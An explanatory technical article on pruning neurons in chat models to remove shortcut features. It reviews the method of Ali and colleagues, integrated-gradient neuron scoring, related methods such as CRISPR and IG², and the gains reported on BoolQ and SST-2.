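# Neuron-level ablation of shortcut features in fine-tuned language models

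## Neurons, shortcuts and the two benchmarks

Neuron-level ablation of shortcut features is a family of methods that try to make a language model more accurate by removing part of it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. During training, it sometimes learns rules that work on one dataset but on little else. Researchers using these methods identify the neurons, or small internal units, that contribute to such rules and set their weights to zero. Ablation means switching a neuron off to see what changes, and pruning means leaving it off permanently. In the central example, *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) pruned part of one layer in each of four chat models, guided by ten examples. They reported higher accuracy on several benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions,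 and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences.

Establishing whether a rise in accuracy came from the loss of a shortcut is much harder than measuring the rise. The answer depends partly on how one defines a neuron and a shortcut.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, this list has 4,096 entries. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (often "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into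 one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. For a yes/no question, the model's answer is whichever of "yes" and "no" has the higher logit.

In its older form the feed-forward block multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use a gated form with three matrices:

down(SiLU(gate(x)) × up(x))

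Here x is the hidden state and × multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and exactly zero at z = 0.

A neuron is one hidden unit of this block. It consists of one row of the gate matrix (g), the matching row of the up matrix (u) and the matching column of the down matrix (d). Its contribution to the output is

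SiLU(g·x) × (u·x) × d

The first two factors are single numbers, and d is a fixed vector of 4,096 numbers. The neuron therefore always adds a multiple of d, and the input determines only the size and sign of that multiple. The block's output is the sum of 14,336 such terms.

Setting the gate row to zero makes g·x = 0 for every input. Because SiLU(0) = 0, the whole product is then zero, and the up row and down column have no effect even though their weights are unchanged. This depends on the activation function being zero at zero and on the gate having no bias term (a constant added to g·x). A sigmoid gate equals one half at zero, so the same edit would multiply the up row's output by one half instead of removing it.

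Zeroing u or d silences the neuron just as completely, so pruning a given set of neurons through the gate, up or down matrix produces the same model. Ali and colleagues compare the three and find that the gate matrix works best. The difference must come from which units they selected or, for the down matrix, from zeroing something other than whole neurons. They also justify choosing the gate matrix by its larger size, but the dimensions they list for the Llama and Mistral models give all three matrices the same number of weights.

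"Neuron-level" can suggest delicate surgery. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 of these neurons, and pruning 5% of a single layer removes about 717.

### Two meanings of "fine-tuned"

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. For some years, fine-tuning usually meant training on one dataset for one task. In *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an earlier Google language model, on 9,400 yes/no questions, which produced a classifier that could only answer yes/no questions.

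Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks, each phrased as a request. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, gathered 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each and trained a model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture. The resulting model, FLAN, could follow instructions for types of task held out of its training, and without worked examples it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The same training lowered scores on the held-out tasks in their models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. They suggested that learning some 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. The models that Ali and colleagues prune have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but they are of a later generation, so the finding may not apply to them.

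The literature on shortcuts uses "fine-tuned" both for models trained on a single task and for chat models, and Ali and colleagues also describe pruning itself as a fine-tuning approach. If a model was fine-tuned on BoolQ alone, a researcher can search the BoolQ training set for the cue that the model picked up, but a chat model has no single source dataset to search. Ali and colleagues discuss mechanisms that may have helped in an "original domain" and do harm in the target domain, but they do not identify the original domain of the neurons they remove.

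### Shortcuts and their look-alikes

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. This definition is broad, and a narrower one is more useful for pruning. Under the narrower definition, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset, is not what the task is about, and stops predicting the label when the data change.

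One BoolQ question asks whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. The passage mentions the Sharks and the Stanley Cup finals, which they reached once and lost. A model that answers "yes" whenever the question's words appear in the passage gets this wrong. The rule has some basis, since Clark and colleagues found that "yes" becomes more likely as question words occur more often in the passage.

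*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) contrasts a sentence calling a film "one of the most compelling variations on this theme" with one that replaces "most" with "least". A model that relies on the word "compelling" classifies both as positive. The cue is partly legitimate, because "compelling" is evidence of praise, but the model is wrong to rely on it alone. An actor's name that happened to occur mostly in bad reviews would be a purer shortcut. In sentiment tasks, shortcuts and weak evidence differ only in degree, which makes a "shortcut neuron" harder to define there.

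Researchers often group other faults with shortcuts. The most important is label preference, a model's tendency to give one answer whatever the input. Song and colleagues list it among the shortcuts as "vanilla-label bias", but it does not depend on a cue, and adding a constant to the logit of the neglected answer would correct it without ablating any neurons. It also produces different errors. A model with an overlap shortcut wrongly answers "yes" when the passage and question share many words and wrongly answers "no" when they share few, while a model that prefers "yes" wrongly gives that answer in both cases.

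Another shortcut is copying answers from the prompt. When a prompt contains solved examples, models tend to repeat the most common answer or the one nearest the end. Ali and colleagues' BoolQ and SST-2 prompts contain only an instruction and the item to classify, so the models have no example answers to copy.

If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the training text, a model can score well by recalling them. Recall can inflate the score before pruning, but it does not directly explain a rise afterwards, because pruning that destroyed the memory should reduce the number of correct answers. Recall also helps with different items than a word-based shortcut does. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that the most memorised SST-2 examples are probably untypical, such as positive sentences with few positive phrases. A word-based shortcut fails on these sentences.

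Developers look for such contamination by matching benchmark text against training text. *Llama 2* (2023) sorts test items by how much of their text appears in the training data, and accepts an effect on the score only if all four resulting subsets differ from expectation by more than two standard errors. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) estimates that contamination raised the scores of the largest model in the first Llama series by 18% on HumanEval, a coding test, and by 25% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. For BoolQ, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) flags 96% of the items as contaminated and estimates gains of 4.0, 4.7 and 3.9 points for its three model sizes. The BoolQ result is weaker evidence of recall than it looks, because the passages come from Wikipedia, which language models train on, and a match on the passage does not mean that the model saw the answer. Also,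 if 96% of about 3,270 questions count as contaminated, only about 130 clean ones remain for comparison, too few to estimate a four-point gain with any confidence.

### BoolQ and SST-2

Clark and colleagues built BoolQ from real Google search queries. They kept queries that began with a word such as "did", "is" or "can" and returned a Wikipedia page among the first five results. Annotators discarded unclear questions, found a passage containing the answer, and marked the answer as "yes" or "no". Adding some 3,000 questions from an older dataset brought the total to about 16,000, with 9,400 for training and roughly 3,200 each for development and testing. The questions average 9 tokens and the passages 108. A model that always answers "yes" gets 62% of the questions right.

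Three of the dataset's creators relabelled 110 questions and found the original labels 90% accurate. Of the eleven disagreements, six concerned debatable questions and five were plain mistakes, so a model that read every passage perfectly might score not much above 90%.

The documented cues in BoolQ are weak. A version of BERT given only the question reached 64.5%, and one given only the passage reached 66.7%, against 62.2% for always answering "yes". Clark and colleagues suspect that plain factual passages, such as the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, are more likely to have "yes" as the answer. Word overlap did not beat always answering "yes", because "yes" is right 51% of the time even among questions that share no word with their passage. A chat model may still use a shortcut it learnt elsewhere, but no cue documented in the dataset can account for most of the success of a chat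 model that scores 75% or more.

SST-2 is the two-way version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Socher and colleagues built the treebank from 10,662 excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, half positive and half negative. They parsed the excerpts into 11,855 sentences and 215,154 phrases, and had three paid annotators rate each phrase on a slider. The two-way version drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, which leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

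Most researchers now use SST-2 through *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language tasks. *GLUE* describes the task as balanced between the classes and as using only sentence-level labels, yet it lists 67,000 training items, ten times the number of training sentences, because the training file contains phrases. The sample item on the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, is the fragment "hide new secretions from the parental units", labelled negative. Researchers have trained on both sentences and phrases, and *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) distinguishes training on the 6,920 sentences from training on 98,794 labelled phrases. The labels of the 1,821 test sentences are hidden, so Ali and colleagues, like many others, report accuracy on the 872 validation sentences. Because they draw their ten examples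 from the 67,000 training items, they choose neurons largely on fragments and test the result on whole sentences.

On SST-2, Socher and colleagues trained a classifier that counts words and ignores their order, and it got 81.8% of full sentences right. Counting pairs of words raised this to 83.1%. Such classifiers do poorly where word order matters. On 21 positive sentences and their negations, the word-pair classifier detected the reversal in 19% of cases, against 71% for their own network, which builds up the meaning of a sentence phrase by phrase. The chat models in Ali and colleagues' experiments start at about 88%, only about five points above the word-pair classifier. A word-based shortcut is therefore a far more plausible source of error in SST-2 than overlap is in BoolQ.

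Both datasets appear in instruction-tuning collections. In FLAN, Wei and colleagues include BoolQ among the reading-comprehension tasks and SST-2 among the sentiment tasks. They left all reading-comprehension tasks out of training when they tested on BoolQ, so training on the dataset did not inflate that score, but a model trained on the full mixture is trained on both datasets. FLAN's task list doesn't establish whether the Llama, Mistral and Qwen chat models were trained on BoolQ and SST-2, but it makes it unsafe to assume they weren't.

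### How far an accuracy can move by chance

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model gets right. The items are a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is about 0.9 points for 92% accuracy on 872 SST-2 sentences, and about 0.7 points for 82% accuracy on 3,270 BoolQ questions. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports such intervals for many of its scores, including 72.6 ± 6.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems.

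It is tempting to compare a model before and after pruning by checking whether the two intervals overlap. That treats the two scores as coming from separate samples, when in fact both models faced the same items and mostly agree on them. The items on which they agree carry no information about which is better. What counts is b, the number of items that only the pruned model gets right, and c, the number that only the original gets right. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for this case, computes

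z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be luck.

Suppose the original model classifies 785 of the 872 sentences correctly and the pruned one 797, a gain of 1.4 points. An unpaired comparison gives z of about 1, which is weak evidence of improvement. If pruning corrected 14 errors and introduced 2, the paired test gives z = 3, which is strong evidence of a real improvement. If it corrected 42 and introduced 30, z is 1.4 and the gain could easily be chance. Both cases produce the same pair of accuracies, so the paired test needs the item-by-item answers, which Ali and colleagues' tables don't include.

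Pruning cannot repair more sentences than the original model got wrong, which limits how low z can be. If a model starts with 775 correct sentences and gains a net 28, about the size of several gains that Ali and colleagues report on SST-2, z stays above 2 for any possible mix of repairs and breakages. Chance in the sampling of test sentences is therefore not the main concern for the larger gains.

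## Scoring neurons by their influence on an answer

Even the smallest of the four models, Llama 2 7B, has 352,256 neurons, so Ali and colleagues need a score to rank them by. They compute it with integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among the things that produced it. Researchers first applied the method to inputs such as pixels and words. The formula changed little when they later applied it to neurons, but the resulting score has a different meaning.

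### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes slightly. It is a natural first estimate of an input's importance, but it can miss inputs that matter where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the output of 1, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

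Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any input, such as a black image, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The attribution to input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1.

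In practice a Riemann sum replaces the integral. The computer takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages them:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. One can check the error by comparing the total of the computed attributions with F(x) − F(x′), because the exact attributions always add up to that difference, a property called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which extends the method to internal neurons, points out that completeness lets one read each attribution as a share of the change in output. When the baseline and the input differ in only one variable, that variable's attribution equals the whole change.

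Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 when its inputs go from a baseline of 0 to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller input all along the path. Another rule, from economics, averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

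The method can expose a shortcut directly when it is applied to inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, and the attributions showed that the network used the word "charles" as evidence of a yes/no question.

### From inputs to neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied integrated gradients to neurons inside BERT to find which ones express a given fact. They used fill-in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron, they raise its activation (the number it passes on) at the blank from 0 to its normal value in 20 steps and add up the gradients of the probability of the correct answer, "Dublin". They keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the maximum. Some of these respond to grammar or wording, so Dai and colleagues repeat the procedure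 with differently worded prompts for the same fact and keep only the neurons that recur in most of them.

This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, out of 36,864. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. How strongly a neuron fires is a poor guide to its effect on a particular answer. A similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation had almost no effect, lowering the probability by 1.5% when set to zero. Those neurons were active on nearly any text, and pairs of facts about different relations shared 1.92 of them on average, compared with 0.09 of the neurons chosen by attribution.

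A GitHub repository, *knowledge neurons*, replicates the experiment on another version of BERT and extends the code to GPT-type models. The reported results for BERT are similar, though the effect on unrelated facts is slightly larger.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), which questions the idea that such neurons store facts, summarizes the original claim as 2 to 5 neurons per fact. Dai and colleagues chose that range themselves, adjusting the recurrence threshold until the average number of neurons fell within it. Their suppression experiment is good evidence that these neurons influence the answer, but it doesn't show that they store the fact or that so few neurons are enough to store it.

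### Ali and colleagues' version

Ali and colleagues keep the path from zero and drop both the correct answer and the filter across prompts. They also scale a neuron's weight instead of its activation. For a question q, let M(q) be the largest logit that the model gives to any token in its vocabulary. The score of neuron j on that question is

IG(nⱼ, q) = wⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂M(q; αwⱼ)/∂wⱼ dα

where M(q; αwⱼ) is the largest logit when the neuron's weight wⱼ stands at a fraction α of its normal value. As before, a Riemann sum over m steps replaces the integral. The final score is the average over the N examples, ten in the main experiments:

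score(nⱼ) = (1/N) × Σᵢ IG(nⱼ, qᵢ), for i = 1 to N

wⱼ is written as a single number in the formula, but a neuron's gate row in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights. Presumably, α scales the whole row and the score sums the contributions of its entries.

This method differs from knowledge neurons in two ways. First, the weight applies to every token, so setting α = 0 silences the neuron throughout the passage and the question, whereas Dai and colleagues silence it only at the blank. Second, averaging across examples is a much looser filter than requiring a neuron to recur across them. A neuron that adds 10 to the largest logit on one example and nothing on the other nine gets the same score as a neuron that adds 1 on all ten.

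### What the score measures

Suppose one neuron is scaled while all the others keep their full weights. Call the largest logit L(α) when the neuron's gate row g stands at αg. By the chain rule, the slope L′(α) is the gradient of M with respect to the row, multiplied entry by entry by g and added up. That is exactly what the formula integrates, so

IG(nⱼ, q) = ∫₀¹ L′(α) dα = L(1) − L(0)

L(1) is the largest logit of the intact model, and L(0) is the largest logit when the gate row is set to zero, which turns the neuron off. The score is therefore the neuron's ablation effect, the largest logit with the neuron minus the largest logit without it. This holds even if the token with the largest logit changes along the path, because the largest logit is still continuous at that point.

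For a single neuron, integrated gradients give the same score as ablation, whatever path is used. Ablation takes less computation because it requires only two runs of the model, one with the neuron and one without it, and no gradients.

Scaling many neurons at once reduces the computation needed for these scores, because a single backward pass yields the gradients for all of them. If all the neurons are scaled by the same fraction α in each pass, m passes produce a full set of scores. However, an individual score no longer equals the effect of ablating that neuron, because completeness now fixes only the sum of the scores. That sum equals the largest logit of the intact model minus the largest logit with every scaled neuron set to zero.

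The equation describes scaling each neuron separately, but the reported running times suggest that Ali and colleagues scaled many neurons together. They report 4.38 seconds per example for Llama 2 7B and between 3.74 and 4.68 seconds across the four models. Scaling 352,256 neurons one by one in 20 steps would take about seven million forward and backward passes per example. Even plain ablation, with one forward pass per neuron, would need some 80,000 passes a second through a model of 7 billion parameters to finish in 4.38 seconds. Twenty joint passes would take about a fifth of a second each, which is an ordinary speed. The running times don't show whether they scaled all layers together or one layer at a time.

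The same arithmetic applies to Dai and colleagues, who needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, or about a second and a half per prompt. Scaling the neurons one by one would have required about 737,000 passes in that time. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* makes the general point that attribution methods struggle at the level of neurons because they require so much computation.

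Ali and colleagues' comparison of weight matrices is a second reason to suspect joint scaling. Zeroing a neuron's gate row or its up row removes the same neuron, so exact one-by-one scores would be identical for the two matrices and lead to the same pruned model. But Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.14% on SST-2 when they computed scores from the gate matrix and 91.02% from the up matrix. A different draw of ten examples or a coarse Riemann sum could also explain the gap.

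### A worked example with two neurons

How far the two procedures can diverge depends on how the neurons interact. Suppose neurons A and B respond to the same cue, and a later layer caps their combined effect at 4. With A at strength a and B at strength b, both between 0 and 1, the largest logit is

10 + min(4, 5a + 3b)

The intact model's largest logit is 14. It falls to 13 without neuron A, stays at 14 without neuron B, and falls to 10 without both. Scaling each neuron alone gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

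When both rise together, 5α + 3α reaches the cap at α = 0.5. The gradients are 5 and 3 up to that point and zero afterwards, so A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5.

| | A | B | Sum of scores | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled one at a time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Scaled together | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |

The number of steps also affects the scores. Five steps would give A 2.0 and B 1.2, for a total of 3.2 instead of 4. With 25 steps the total would be 3.84, which is within 5% of 4, the margin Sundararajan and colleagues aim for.

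Joint scaling does better here because it gives a nonzero score to the backup neuron B, which single ablation scores at zero. But on the function min(x₁, x₂) from above, integrated gradients give x₂ a score of 0, even though removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0 and so has an ablation effect of 1. Two neurons can behave this way when a later layer responds only if both are active.

Ali and colleagues then prune hundreds of top-ranked neurons at once, and neither kind of score predicts the effect. Single ablation effects don't add up to the effect of removing the whole set (see the first row of the table). Joint scores add up to the combined effect only when summed over all the scaled neurons, and the pruned set is a small part of those. If the scaling covers every layer, the path also begins at a model with no working feed-forward blocks, so many of the gradients come from networks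 that can hardly produce sensible answers.

### The largest logit and the margin

Another difficulty is choosing which output the score should track. Adding the same constant to every logit raises the largest logit by that constant but leaves all the probabilities and the answer unchanged. Suppose a model gives "yes" a logit of 12 and "no" a logit of 11. Neuron C adds 3 to both, while neuron D adds 1 to "yes" and subtracts 1 from "no". Neuron C contributes more to the largest logit (3, compared with 1 for neuron D), but it contributes nothing to the margin, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Neuron D contributes 2 to the margin.

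| | "yes" | "no" | Answer | Drop in largest logit | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 12 | 11 | yes | | |
| Without C | 9 | 8 | yes | 3 | 0 |
| Without D | 11 | 12 | no | 0 | 2 |

Ranking by the largest logit puts C first, although removing C doesn't change the answer, and puts D last, although D determines the answer. If the score always used the "yes" logit instead of whichever logit is largest, D would score 1, still well below C. Ranking by the margin reverses the order.

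A logit is a poor measure of confidence unless it is compared with the other logits, though Ali and colleagues describe the largest one as the model's most confident prediction. They also take the maximum over the entire vocabulary. If the highest-scoring first token is "The" or a line break, the score measures support for a token that isn't an answer.

Dai and colleagues use probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit. But scores based on probabilities can understate a neuron's influence when the model already gives one answer a probability near 1. If removing a neuron lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.999 to 0.99, the score is only 0.009, even though the logit gap between "yes" and "no" has shrunk by 2.3 (assuming that these two answers share all the probability).

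The margin has neither problem, and there is precedent for it. Yin and Neubig's contrastive explanations (2022) attribute the model's preference for one token over another rather than the score of a single token. *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2*, a worked example for the Inseq software library, applies their method to the intermediate layers of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But a neuron that multiplies all logits by 1.1 widens every margin by a tenth without changing any answer. Detecting this requires running the ablation and checking whether answers flip.

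### Scoring without labels

Ali and colleagues present the scores' lack of need for labels as an advantage. The drawback is that a high score means only that a neuron supports the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The complete method does require labels, because it chooses the layer and share by accuracy on the same ten examples.

Suppose one neuron raises the "yes" logit when the passage repeats the question's words, and another raises it when the passage supports a "yes". If the passage does both and "yes" is correct, both neurons score high, and knowing the label doesn't help tell them apart. That requires questions where the cue and the correct answer disagree, such as the one about the San Jose Sharks and the Stanley Cup, and a random sample of ten questions may contain very few.

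One of Ali and colleagues' own comparisons gives some reason to doubt that the score singles out shortcuts. Pruning Llama 3.1 8B using BoolQ examples it had answered correctly gave 85.25% accuracy, compared with 79.81% using examples it had answered incorrectly. On correctly answered examples, the top-scoring neurons are the ones that most support correct answers. Ali and colleagues suggest that confident correct answers reveal spurious patterns well, while errors have many causes. That is possible, but the same examples also influence the choice of layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scores.

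Averaging also biases the scores toward neurons that support the model's most frequent answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" on seven of ten examples and "no" on three. A neuron that always adds 1 to the "yes" logit raises the largest logit on seven examples and scores 0.7, provided that removing it never flips the answer. A neuron that always adds 1 to the "no" logit scores 0.3. Pruning the highest-scoring neurons first therefore tends to weaken the model's most frequent answer, whether or not a shortcut is involved, and accuracy will rise if the model was overusing that answer.

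### CRISPR: attributing the wrong answer

Labels allow a more pointed score. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination*, look for neurons that support wrong answers in particular. Their method, CRISPR, has nothing to do with gene editing, and the name is a contraction of "CalibRating InStruction Bias via Bias Neuron PRuning". It works as follows:

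1. For each example, take the wrong answer to which the model gives the highest probability and call it the biased output. This avoids having to list biased answers by hand, but it requires the correct label.
2. Score each neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the biased output's probability. This is integrated gradients with a single step, taken at full activation, so it is cheap but can miss neurons where the function is flat.
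3. Compute the same score for the correct answer, set negative values to zero, and subtract the result. The aim is to spare neurons that the model needs for any answer, such as those involved in understanding the instruction.
4. Take the highest value over the tokens of the text, then add up over the examples, giving more weight to those where the biased output had a high probability. Finally, average over ten paraphrases of the instruction.
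5. Rank the neurons of all layers together and prune from the top, up to 1% of them, stopping according to accuracy on a small labelled set.

Yang and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than Ali and colleagues, to include units in the attention blocks. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and a model called T-Zero, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and computed the scores from 20 examples. Three of the six datasets come from BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. In many of these questions, the text doesn't give enough information, so the right response is "can't answer". The other three datasets test whether two texts have the same meaning or whether one supports the other.

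Accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. For the smallest Flan-T5, it rose from 43.4% to 62.9% on BBQ's questions about disability, and from 61.0% to 73.3% on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are equivalent. The results also became less sensitive to the instruction's wording. On MRPC, the standard deviation across the ten paraphrases fell from 4.17 points to 0.65. The Flan-T5 models lost between 3 and 170 neurons. The smallest model lost 4 on MRPC, whereas Ali and colleagues remove at least several hundred.

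Ablating an equal number of random neurons barely changed accuracy, so the choice of neurons clearly matters. The subtraction in step 3 matters much less. Without it, the smallest Flan-T5 still kept 4.7 of its 6.1 points of gain on BBQ's questions about economic status and 11.2 of its 12.3 points on MRPC. This is unsurprising in a task with two answers, because their probabilities nearly add up to one, so a neuron that raises the probability of the wrong answer already lowers that of the right one. Most of the gain seems to come from targeting neurons that promote the wrong answer.

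It is less clear whether these neurons carry a bias in any specific sense. A model's most likely wrong answer can result from a stereotype, a misread sentence or a general preference for one label. On MRPC with the smallest model, an earlier method that only corrects the output probabilities for label preference scored 75.0%, slightly better than CRISPR. On the BBQ sets, the same correction lowered the accuracy of all the Flan-T5 models. Yang and colleagues also show two MRPC items on which pruning changed the answer in opposite directions, from "not equivalent" to "equivalent" and the reverse. A fixed shift towards one label could not cause both changes, although the two items were selected and their instructions were worded differently.

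### IG²: attributing a gap between groups

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, use a difference as the target from the start. They study stereotypes in BERT and two related models with sentences such as "The Gender of this lonely person is __", where a fair model would fill the blank with either gender equally often. Their score, integrated gap gradients or IG², follows the activation path of Dai and colleagues with the same 20 steps, but it tracks the absolute difference between the probabilities of two groups:

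IG²(wⱼ) = wⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂|P(d₁ | αwⱼ) − P(d₂ | αwⱼ)|/∂wⱼ dα

Here wⱼ is the neuron's activation, and d₁ and d₂ are the two groups, for instance "female" and "male". By the same derivation as above, scaling one neuron alone gives the gap with the neuron minus the gap without it. Anything that raises both probabilities equally cancels out. Liu and colleagues then set every neuron scoring at least a fifth of the maximum to zero. In BERT, this removes fewer than 15 neurons on average, even for ethnicity, the category with the most.

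In one test, silencing these neurons narrowed the gap between genders for negative adjectives by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

Their most useful comparison here is with a variant called Union_IG, which applies ordinary integrated gradients to each group separately and silences all the neurons found for either. The comparison uses StereoSet, a benchmark with two main scores. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, ideally 50. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one, ideally 100.

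| RoBERTa | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.5 | 91.7 |
| After IG² | 57.4 | 91.4 |
| After Union_IG | 53.8 | 30.6 |

Union_IG does better on the first score, but a model that chose sentences at random would score a perfect 50 there, and Union_IG's language score of 30.6 is worse than guessing. The neurons that support one answer evidently include many that the model needs to produce sensible text, while those that support the difference between two answers include few. Part of the damage may come from the number of neurons removed, since a union of two sets is at least as large as either set. Like Union_IG, Ali and colleagues' method targets a single answer, using its logit, so it depends on the later search to discard layers where pruning does harm.

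Because the threshold is relative, the number of "bias neurons" does not measure how biased a model is. If every neuron contributed half as much to the gap, the count would be the same. Liu and colleagues found about ten per case in both RoBERTa and FairBERTa, a version retrained to reduce stereotypes. The retraining had moved many of these neurons from the last layers to the first, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this shift is why the retraining works.

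IG² needs no labels, which is justified in its original setting because any gap between the groups is unwanted. On BoolQ, however, a gap between "yes" and "no" is the model's answer. To use IG² there, one would first have to identify the mistaken gaps, using either labels or pairs of questions that differ only in the suspected cue.

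## Choosing what to remove, and the reported gains on BoolQ and SST-2

A ranking of neurons does not determine which layer to prune or how much of it. To choose both, Ali and colleagues prune the model in a few hundred different ways, test each version on a handful of labelled examples and keep the one that performs best.

### The algorithm

For one model and one task, the procedure runs as follows:

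1. Draw ten examples at random from the task's training set. These form the adaptation set.
2. Score every neuron by how much its gate row contributes to the largest logit, averaged over the ten examples.
3. In one layer, set the gate rows of the top-scoring 5% of neurons to zero and measure accuracy. Starting again from the intact model, do the same with 10%, 15% and so on, up to 40%.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other layer.
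5. Keep the layer and share that gave the highest accuracy, and prune the model permanently in that way.

A model with 32 layers and eight possible pruning shares has 256 candidates. The pseudocode goes up to 50% instead of 40%, which would make 320. The method trains no weights and leaves those outside the pruned rows unchanged. Ali and colleagues still call it fine-tuning because it adapts a model to a task.

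Their remark that pruning brings Llama 2 to 93.54% on SST-2 without labelled data is misleading, because only the scoring in step 2 works without labels. The method uses ten labels, although that is very few.

It is less clear which examples the search uses. The method section mentions a held-out validation set, and the pseudocode lists that set separately from the examples used for scoring. But according to the introduction and an appendix, the same ten examples are used for scoring and for choosing the layer and share. The second account is more explicit, though one of the results below is hard to reconcile with it.

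The method removes neurons from a single layer, so even the largest share tested in the main search is only 1.25% of Llama 3.1's neurons. That is still 5,734 neurons, far more than either Dai and colleagues or Yang and colleagues switched off.

Scoring the ten examples takes less than a minute. The search requires another 2,560 forward passes (256 candidates on ten examples each), which probably take a few minutes.

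Ali and colleagues remove the neurons that matter most, hoping to improve the model's answers. This differs from ordinary pruning, which makes a model smaller without changing its answers by removing the weights that matter least.

### The gains by model

All four models improved on both benchmarks. The last column of each table shows the net reduction in errors after pruning, as a share of the original model's errors.

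| BoolQ | Before | After | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.52 | 78.12 | 7.60 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.19 | 82.35 | 7.16 | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.14 | 87.65 | 1.51 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.04 | 84.43 | 2.39 | 13% |

| SST-2 | Before | After | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.63 | 93.54 | 4.91 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.87 | 92.14 | 3.27 | 29% |
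| Mistral 7B | 87.95 | 92.43 | 4.48 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.61 | 90.36 | 2.75 | 22% |

On BoolQ, the models that start lowest gain the most. Llama 3.1 starts 11 points behind Mistral, a model of similar size, and pruning closes about half that gap. Something specific to the Llama models, or to how they handle this prompt, seems to lower their BoolQ scores. On SST-2, the four models start within 1.3 points of one another, and all gain a few points.

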